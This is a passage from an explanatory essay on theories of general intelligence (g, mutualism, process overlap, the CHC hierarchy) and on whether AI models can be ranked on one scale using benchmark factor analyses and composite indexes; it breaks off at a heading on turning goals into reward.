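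*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reviews three objections that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is surprising if every ability draws on the same pool of bonds. The last objection is the strongest, because a defender of Thomson can answer the other two by saying we are bad at guessing which bonds a test uses.

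Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Every bond can contribute to the score on any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and a test's share of the bonds is equivalent to its *g* loading. The algebra is right, but the two theories still differ in what they imply about people. Two people could have the same number of bonds but share hardly any of them, and they would then have nothing in common that deserved to be called their *g*. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but offer radically different interpretations of how the brain works. Evidence for one over the other would have to come from something other than test correlations.

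### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's bonds are fixed when the test begins. Van der Maas and colleagues looked instead at how abilities develop, and borrowed their mathematics from the study of ecosystems. They suggest that a child's abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They call this mutualism, and describe the growth of each ability *x*ᵢ by

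d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities *j*. The first term describes an ability growing by itself, quickly at first and then levelling off at a limit *K*ᵢ, which depends on biological resources such as the size of the relevant part of the brain. The speed of growth is *a*ᵢ. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

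When growth stops, the left side is zero and the equation reduces to *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. Suppose there are only two abilities, memory and language, and each *M* is 0.5. A child whose limits are both 3 reaches 6 in both. A child whose limit is 4 for memory and 3 for language reaches about 7.3 in memory and 6.7 in language. The second child's higher limit for memory raised both scores.

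Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and gave every person limits that were unrelated to one another. When the abilities did not help each other, their correlations were close to zero. When they did, and each *M* was 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5, and a model with a single general factor fitted the scores well. A third simulation, in which the abilities did not interact but the limits were correlated, as a *g* theorist would expect, produced almost the same results. In the mutualism simulation, people had high overall scores for different reasons. One might have had an exceptionally high limit for memory, another for language, and a third no low limits.

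The theory also fits evidence about development. In a study that van der Maas and colleagues cite, test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18, as one would expect if abilities begin separately and take years to influence each other. But the researchers chose the values of *M* themselves and did not fit the model to real children. Their simulations prove that a general factor can appear without a general cause. Whether this happens in people depends on how much one ability helps another, which psychologists have to measure by following children over time or by training one ability and seeing whether others improve.

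### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but they say which elements the tests share. Most mental tests require people to keep a goal in mind, resist distraction and switch attention at the right moment, which psychologists call executive processes. People also use verbal processes in a vocabulary test and spatial ones in a rotation test. Scores on the two tests correlate because people use executive processes in both.

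In Thomson's theory the contributions of the elements add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory, the executive processes are a bottleneck. Suppose the chance of solving a problem is the chance of staying focused multiplied by the chance of managing its verbal or spatial part. Someone whose chances are 0.9 on verbal parts and 0.5 on spatial parts would solve about 86 per cent of verbal problems and 48 per cent of spatial ones with excellent focus (0.95), but only 36 and 20 per cent with poor focus (0.4). Poor focus therefore makes failure likely even on verbal problems, where this person is strong.

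Kovacs and Conway (2019) use the bottleneck to explain two findings that a simple theory of *g* does not. The first is that correlations between tests are higher among people of lower ability, whom the bottleneck often limits, than among people of high ability, whose scores mostly reflect their particular strengths. The second is that a person's worst performances on a task predict *g* better than their best ones do. The theory also explains why remembering the last word of each sentence while reading a series of sentences predicts intelligence better than remembering a list of words. Remembering a list is mostly storage, while the sentence task also requires control of attention.

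Kovacs and Conway deny that the executive processes are *g* under another name. They quote another psychologist's description of these processes as "an executive committee". In their account, the processes work largely independently, and no single one has to be involved in every test. Linda Gottfredson disagreed in her reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). The dispute is partly verbal, since a *g* theorist could call the whole set of processes *g*. It would no longer be verbal if researchers found that the processes vary separately from person to person, because two people could then have the same *g* for quite different reasons. Kovacs and Conway admit that psychologists have so far defined executive processes only broadly.

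### The hierarchy of abilities

Spearman's simplest model, with one general factor and a separate specific factor for each test, was later abandoned. Spearman himself had noticed a problem with it in 1904, when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The element common to the Latin pair correlated with the element common to the French pair at only 0.86, so about a quarter of what the two Latin exercises shared was specific to Latin rather than due to general intelligence.

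The American psychologist Louis Thurstone found many such clusters, and in 1938 proposed replacing *g* with several unrelated primary abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability. But these abilities turned out to correlate, so a general factor could still be derived from them. Most psychologists now combine the two ideas. According to *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), there is wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top.

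The best-known version is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on existing knowledge, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skills. His student John Horn added further broad abilities. John Carroll then reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for a list of digits. The middle level contains about ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, visual processing, short-term memory, retrieval from long-term memory and processing speed, and the top level contains only *g*.

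Although the hierarchy is partly named after Horn, he did not believe in its top level, and the data do not require it. Kovacs and Conway note that a model with correlated broad abilities and no *g* describes the same scores at least as well, though it does not summarize those correlations. The hierarchy describes well which tests go together, but like Spearman's original factor, it is compatible with overlapping processes and with abilities that help each other grow. Van der Maas and colleagues got a similar hierarchy from their simulation just by letting abilities help others in the same group more than those outside it.

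### Gardner and Gould

Howard Gardner rejected the top of the hierarchy for other reasons. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. He looked for abilities that brain damage can destroy or spare separately, that prodigies have to an extraordinary degree, and that have their own course of development. He did not derive the intelligences from test scores.

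Psychologists who work with tests reply that these abilities are distinct but not independent. In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all had substantial *g* loadings, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests had lower ones. Gardner objects that short tests mostly measure linguistic and logical skill, which could explain some of the overlap, and he would prefer to watch people do real work in each field. But until someone measures the intelligences in a way he accepts, there is no evidence that they are independent, and Spearman's results suggest they are not. Spearman found that music students' talent correlated at 0.63 with their marks in classics, although the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.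 Gardner's claim that people have separable abilities is better supported, and the hierarchy also allows for it.

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. Factor analysis summarises a table of correlations, and it can summarise the same table in several ways. Thurstone had redrawn the axes so that clusters of abilities replaced the general factor. Gould asked how *g* could be a real thing in the head if a different choice of axes could make it disappear.

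Carroll and Jensen replied that Thurstone's clusters were themselves correlated, so *g* had moved up a level rather than vanished. Jensen added that scientists in every field infer things they cannot see, and he did not regard *g* as a mental process anyway. There is also evidence that *g* is less arbitrary than Gould suggested. A 2004 study cited by Kovacs and Conway found that general factors from different sets of tests were practically identical, provided that each set was varied enough. Tredoux adds that Thomson, who warned against treating factors as things, repeatedly treated his own bonds that way.

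These replies justify the calculation, but they don't identify a cause. In 1904, Spearman wrote cautiously of a common function "or group of Functions" and declined to discuss its nature. Science News' *Essence of g* reports that he later linked *g* to "mental energy". Gould's criticism applies to that later claim, but not to psychologists who use *g* only as a summary.

### Differences between people and the make-up of a mind

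Even a psychologist who avoids reification can misread a factor by looking for it inside one person. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still reason and remember but would not have *g*. Factors are derived from correlations, which describe how people differ from one another and so require a population. Factor analysis would therefore miss an ability that everyone had to the same degree, however essential it was. Similarly, every car needs an engine, but identical engines can't explain why some cars are faster than others. A factor extracted from the scores of AI models would likewise describe only how those models differ.

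Kovacs and Conway therefore separate two claims about a man named John. The first, which the correlations support, is that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably do better than most on a rotation test. The second is that John used his general intelligence to answer both. The correlations do not show this, and evidence from brain damage counts against it. One injury can impair a person's spatial abilities but not their verbal ones, and another can do the reverse. If John used a single ability for both tests, it is hard to see how an injury could impair his performance on only one.

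A single quantity also does not easily explain how scores have changed over time. During the twentieth century, average scores on tests of fluid reasoning rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. Vocabulary has a high *g* loading, so an increase in *g* should have raised vocabulary scores considerably. Some *g* theorists reply that the gains occurred in narrower abilities and did not change *g*. That is possible, but it would mean that a person's IQ can rise by 15 points without any change in the quantity it is supposed to reflect.

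Kovacs and Conway conclude that *g* is an index, like socioeconomic status. Researchers calculate a family's status from its income, education and occupations, but the status doesn't cause any of these. In their view, *g* likewise summarises performance on many tests without causing it. Their evidence makes it unlikely that a single general ability is at work in every task. It is weaker against Jensen's version of the theory, in which *g* reflects something that affects all abilities at once, such as the speed of mental operations. They reply that speed explains only part of what the tests share, and that the condition of the brain's connecting fibres, a promising candidate, explains about 10 per cent of the variation in *g*.

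### What g predicts

*g* can be a useful index without being a cause. It predicts success at school better than almost any other single measurement of a child. The American Psychological Association's 1996 report put the correlation between IQ and school grades at about 0.50. Bettina Roth and colleagues (2015) combined 240 samples with more than 100,000 pupils and found a correlation of 0.54 after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed over 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between *g* at age 11 and a general factor of examination results at 16. Their figure is higher partly because they combined many examinations and removed much of the random error. Test scores at 11 accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in mathematics results but only 18 per cent in art and design.

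Some of this success is unsurprising, since schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic and the tests include both. Schooling also raises IQ, so causation does not run only from intelligence to grades. But according to *The Psychologist*, about half of the variation between people in test performance is stable from age 11 to about 80.

The most cited figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance used to be 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave in 1998. Most of the studies behind it had found much lower correlations, which were then corrected upward. One of the corrections is for restriction of range. If an employer hires only high scorers, the workers' scores will vary less than those of all the applicants, and this lowers the correlation. If the correlation among workers is 0.30 and applicants' scores are one and a half times as spread out, the standard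 correction raises the figure to about 0.43.

In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had been applying this correction to studies that did not warrant it. Most of the studies had tested current employees who had not been hired on the basis of the test, so their scores should be nearly as varied as those of applicants. Without the correction, the estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31, below the 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues gave for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions.

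In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that the range of scores among current workers can still be restricted, because employers select on other qualities that correlate with intelligence and weak performers leave. The right correction depends on how restricted the range is, which many of the old studies did not record. Sackett and colleagues are right that one cannot apply a large correction taken from studies of a different kind, but making no correction assumes that the restriction is small, which will sometimes be wrong. The true figure for those studies may well be between 0.31 and 0.51.

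Much of the evidence is also old, coming from American jobs of more than fifty years ago. When Sackett and another group of colleagues examined 113 studies from this century, they obtained a corrected correlation of only 0.22. The different estimates imply different chances that an employer who relies on the test will be right. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, someone who scores above average on the test has about a 67 per cent chance of being an above-average worker if the correlation is 0.51, 60 per cent if it is 0.31, and 57 per cent if it is 0.22.

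## Can AI systems be ranked on one scale?

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark might contain school arithmetic and another programming exercises. A researcher can treat models like people taking mental tests and check whether those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, as Spearman found among schoolchildren. If they do, a single score may summarise the models fairly.

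### Factors in benchmark scores

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Most of the models were of the same generation as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. The correlations between tasks were largely positive and averaged 0.56. Factor analysis produced three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, but a second method that copes better with small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.

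Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so a *g* theorist could place a general factor above them, as psychologists did with Thurstone's primary abilities. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is harder to fit on a single scale. The second correlation is partly due to one very small model with an extremely low score. Still, if the same training improves one ability and damages another, it makes little sense to ask whether the model has moved up or down overall.

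Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, reading, specialist knowledge and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. Both figures are higher than in people, whose test scores usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

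Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and none tested spatial ability. But the six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average, slightly above the 0.55 to 0.60 for the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities below the general factor, as in the hierarchy of human abilities. That model produced impossible values, and a single-factor model fitted poorly. Their published result comes from a third model, which they adjusted after seeing the data. It has a general factor and one smaller factor that combines knowledge with reading. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, as when one pupil outscores another because she has had more lessons.

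Krakauer (2026) asked in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* whether the general factor has changed as models have improved. He collected scores for 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This one sum accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

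Newer models are better at nearly everything, which could produce such a figure by itself. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All the correlations were still positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Models that scored above the trend in mathematics usually did so in science too.

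The "fall" in his title is less certain. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer thinks the share fell because developers began to specialise. He says release dates cannot explain the fall, because there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and by his own estimate competition mathematics scores were rising by 34 points a year. The later models were also closer to the maximum score, which leaves less room for them to differ, and two samples of seven could easily be 15 points apart by chance. For the period after September 2024 he reports 64 per cent on four benchmarks, but from only four models, too few for a statistical test.

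He also removes the general component and finds that the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, with seven of them negative. He infers that models trade one ability for another. This result mostly follows from how the component is removed. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. The five remainders must then add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of trade-offs, though the pattern of correlations may be. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

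### A common factor without a common ability

Rich schools can hire better teachers in every subject, so schools with good French results tend to have good mathematics results, even if learning French does nothing for a pupil's mathematics. Similarly, AI developers with large budgets train larger models on more text, and that text includes law, history and computer code.

The algebra is the same as for *g* loadings. Suppose a model's size correlates at 0.8 with both its score on a law test and its score on a programming test, and nothing else connects the two scores. The scores will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, even though neither skill helps the other and no third skill is involved in both.

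Size alone does not account for the correlations between tests. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. If size correlated that strongly with each test, it alone would produce correlations between tests of only about 0.29, far below 0.73. Models also have other things in common. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers know the benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores on them. Nearly all the models use the same basic design, the transformer.

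These explanations are hard to separate from a common ability, because a model trained on more text may learn something general from it. Correlations among finished models cannot show whether training in one subject improves performance in another. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, giving one extra mathematics, and checking whether it answers legal questions better.

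As with people, these correlations also cannot reveal an ability that does not vary between models. If no model could remember yesterday's conversation, no factor for that kind of memory would appear, even if users badly needed it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has made the best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues explain that one benchmark is not enough because it cannot distinguish between models that all score 0 per cent, or between models that all score 100 per cent, even if their abilities differ.

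The index gets around this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one. Suppose old models were tested only on an easy benchmark and new ones only on a hard benchmark, but a few models in between were tested on both. The results from those few models show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old models can be compared with the new ones.

Epoch AI borrowed the method, item response theory, from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

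1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the difficulty is 140 and the steepness is 0.1, a model at 130 should score about 27 per cent and a model at 150 about 73 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it.

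"Difficult" here therefore means difficult for AI models. If the models that prove theorems cannot count forks, a fork-counting benchmark could rank as hard even though people find the task easy.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score was 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 142.3 in December 2024. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship model a score of 167.

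The index's zero point is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra do not mean that the newer model is 11 per cent more capable. Under the formula, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount wherever the model starts. This makes the index an interval scale, on which 17 points represent the same difference at any level, but only because Epoch chose that formula. A different curve could fit the same results and keep the models in the same order but space them differently. That could affect Epoch's claim that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

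The index also assumes a single capability without testing whether one exists. If one model is excellent at programming and weak at science, and another is the opposite, both may get the same middling score, and adding more programming benchmarks would put the first model ahead. Epoch AI has said it plans to let users choose their own benchmarks, which would show how much a ranking depends on that choice.

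### A score built on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on human cognitive abilities instead of existing benchmarks. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The scale covers ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision, speed and several kinds of memory, and each is worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

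Giving every ability equal weight is itself a judgement, because it implies that speed matters as much as reasoning. The weights also depend on how one divides the list of abilities. Three of the ten are forms of memory, on which GPT-5 scored 4, 0 and 4 out of 10. If we combined those three into one ability and weighted the remaining eight equally, the same results would give GPT-5 an overall score of about 65 per cent instead of 57.

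Adding the scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Someone who thinks a mind without lasting memory can do very little might prefer to multiply them, which would give GPT-5 a total score of zero. Kovacs and Conway's account of the executive bottleneck also uses multiplication.

Categories drawn from differences between people also may not suit AI models, which may differ from one another in other ways. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model is some evidence of this, though several of their tests measured those abilities poorly. The ten separate scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report avoid most of these problems. They can show, for example, that a model has no long-term memory, which a reader couldn't learn from the total.

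### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose system X scores 90 on programming and 40 on writing, while system Y scores 60 and 75.

| System | Programming | Writing | Equal weights | 70% programming, 30% writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 | 65 | 75 |
| Y | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 64.5 |

Y is ahead when programming counts for half of the total, and X is ahead when it counts for 70 per cent. The order changes at about 54 per cent, and the scores give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that point.

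A particular purpose can determine how much weight each capability should get. A software company has good reason to give programming 70 per cent of the total, but a newspaper has good reason to give it less. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, health care and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks, so the same models may rank differently for a lawyer and an accountant. These weights are not arbitrary, but frequency is a debatable standard, since a doctor may rarely need to recognise a heart attack but badly needs to get it right.

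Some comparisons don't require choosing particular weights. A system that scored 95 on programming and 80 on writing would rank above both X and Y under any weighting that gave each ability a positive weight.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being on one scale, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weight them, so for any formula that scores a system, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

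Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. People learn languages easily, but they have tiny working memories, cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and are much worse than dolphins at echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it does not. They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

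One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is the adversarial image, a picture that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program gives it the wrong label. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack intelligence, whereas critics treat the mistakes as proof that the program has learned nothing about what it labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on an IQ test settles whether a system has general intelligence. By this standard, the machine that proves theorems but miscounts forks has an unusual mix of abilities, and we learn little by asking whether it is smarter than a waiter.

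The argument proves that any single score involves a choice, but how much the choice matters depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. Suppose one tester gives programming 90 per cent of the weight and writing 10 per cent, while another does the opposite. If the two abilities vary equally and correlate at 0.73 across models, the testers' totals will correlate at about 0.82, so they will mostly agree. If the abilities are unrelated, the totals will correlate at only about 0.22. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly recognise this when they say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They also admit that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

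The case against a single ranking is strong for comparisons between kinds of mind and weaker for comparisons between similar AI models. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models have had the opposite profile. Either could rank first, depending on how much weight each kind of task is reasonably given. Two language models of similar design usually have more similar profiles, so different reasonable weightings will more often rank them in the same order.

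### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions that AI researchers often hold without stating them. Realists believe intelligence is one universal capacity that scientists can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe there are many capacities, each tied to the surroundings in which it works, and that no common standard exists.

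A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path, by different methods. A pluralist replies that the observer invented the common problem and the ant is doing something else.

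Realists and pluralists have the same dispute about AI. When larger models improve on many tasks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence. If a model fails at planning, they expect engineers to supply the missing part, so they worry most about a superintelligent system. Pluralists think the improvement shows developers getting better at satisfying their own tests, and they suspect that a model that fails at planning works in a fundamentally different way from a person. They therefore worry most about harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal courts.

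A general factor in benchmark scores does not settle the dispute between realists and pluralists, because realists expected it and pluralists can attribute it to shared training data and similar tests. Realists would have less evidence if the factor disappeared among models with the same size and training data. If training in one field regularly improved performance in distant ones, pluralists would have to explain why.

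Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with strict pluralism. If any strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Someone who thinks ants and people are intelligent in different ways can still compare two AI systems for the same job. A hospital, for example, can give both systems the same scans and count the mistakes. Many researchers hold a view between strict pluralism and the belief that intelligence is one thing, and someone who doubts that it is one thing can still publish an overall ranking because customers find it convenient.

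### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that generality is the wrong goal and that humans are not general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, who loses to ordinary chess software. They argue that we call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people. They think the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues contradicts itself because it treats humans, a specialised species, as the model of generality.

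Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but most possible problems interest nobody. A person who can learn medicine, plumbing and law is general in the sense an employer cares about.

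Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialized systems outperform general ones. A system with limited resources will be better at predicting how proteins fold if it does not also have to do laundry. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem supports their argument less than it seems to, because it covers all possible problems, including those without any pattern, whereas real tasks often share structure. They themselves note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete. The positive correlations between benchmarks do not refute their argument, since a bigger budget can improve performance on every benchmark while each developer still faces trade-offs within its own budget. Burnell and colleagues' result for instruction training looks like such a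 trade-off.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging systems by how quickly they learn new tasks that matter, including tasks that no human can do. This would credit a system that does not yet know a job but could master it in a day. But a tester who wants a ranking must still decide how much weight to give each task, since one system might learn languages quickly and games slowly, and another the reverse. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks matter.

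### What a composite can predict

Like *g*, a composite score can be a useful predictor even if it doesn't reflect a single ability. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two models on one benchmark will also be better on a benchmark from another category about three times in four. An index based on many benchmarks should predict somewhat better, because the peculiarities of each test partly cancel out.

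Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores on each benchmark, so that users can see what a value means. Since the index is calculated from those benchmarks, a good match between expected and actual scores is not surprising. A harder test would be to calculate the index without one benchmark and see how well it predicts scores on that benchmark.

Several scores may predict an AI system's performance better than one. Burnell and colleagues suggest using a model's scores for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling to predict how well it will do on a new task, provided one knows which abilities the task requires. For a summarising task, one would look mainly at the comprehension score. Using three scores keeps much of the convenience of a single index and loses less information.

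Predictions are likely to be less accurate for buyers than the headline correlations imply, because buyers usually choose among recent models, while the correlations also include old models that are worse at everything. In Krakauer's data, removing the effect of release date lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, which is still high enough to be useful for prediction.

A composite score is much less informative about any one task, especially for a system with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. A restaurant that wants a machine to set tables could use composite scores to draw up a shortlist, but it should then watch each machine set a table for six.

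## What if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals?

A tester cannot work out from test scores alone how much each task should count, so some researchers have started from what all tasks have in common, which is a goal. Perhaps intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. The American psychologist William James came close to this idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), while looking for a sign that a thing has a mind.

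James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Unlike the filings, he changes his path to reach the same end. James took the pursuit of future ends, together with the choice of means to them, as the mark of mind.

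An observer can apply this test without sharing a language with the subject. James imagined a frog that swims up for air and finds an upturned jar of water above it. A bubble would stay lodged under the jar, but the frog explores, swims back down and comes up outside the rim. But Romeo passes too, and James gave no way to tell which of them does better, since they want different things and face different obstacles.

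### Success in life

Robert Sternberg, who helped organise the 1986 symposium, defined human intelligence in terms of achieving goals. Legg and Hutter quote his account of "successful intelligence" in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as a person's skill in achieving whatever they want to attain in life, within their own society and culture. One person may want good grades and another to be a basketball player or an actress. Sternberg thought people succeed by combining analytical, creative and practical abilities, and that conventional tests mostly measure the analytical ones.

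He and his collaborators tested this theory in the Rainbow Project, whose results they published in 2006. They gave nearly 800 American students, mostly in their first year at college, new tests alongside the SAT, the usual admissions test. In the creative tests, students captioned cartoons and wrote short stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers". In the practical ones, they judged how to handle everyday problems at college and at work. SAT scores alone accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in first-year grades, and adding the new tests raised this to about 20 per cent. SAT scores and high-school grades together accounted for about 16 per cent, and adding the new tests raised this to about 25 per cent.

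These are large gains for an admissions test, but they are weaker evidence for three separate abilities. Scores on the multiple-choice tests tended to correlate with one another whether the tests were meant to measure analytical, creative or practical ability, so scores depended on the form of a question as well as its content. A test can also improve the prediction of grades by measuring something other than intelligence, such as fluent writing or willingness to make an effort.

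Linda Gottfredson had already attacked the practical part of the theory in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). Sternberg and his colleagues claimed to have found a general practical intelligence that was distinct from *g* and predicted success at least as well. Gottfredson replied that they had ignored contrary evidence and reported their results selectively, and that a few poorly documented studies in five occupations could not establish a second general ability. Her complaints about reporting apply only to those earlier studies of what people learn informally at work, but her point about generality also applies to the Rainbow Project, because first-year grades are a narrow sample of what people try to achieve.

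The choice of grades also fits poorly with Sternberg's own definition. A student who came to college to play basketball, and studied just enough to stay on the team, may have achieved her goal and still counted as a failure. Scoring each student by their own goal would not solve the problem, since someone who wants very little can easily get it. To compare people or machines by their success, a tester has to give them the same goals or have a rule for combining different ones. Legg and Hutter proposed to do both, by testing every agent on every goal that a computer program can specify and combining the results in one sum.

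### Turning goals into reward

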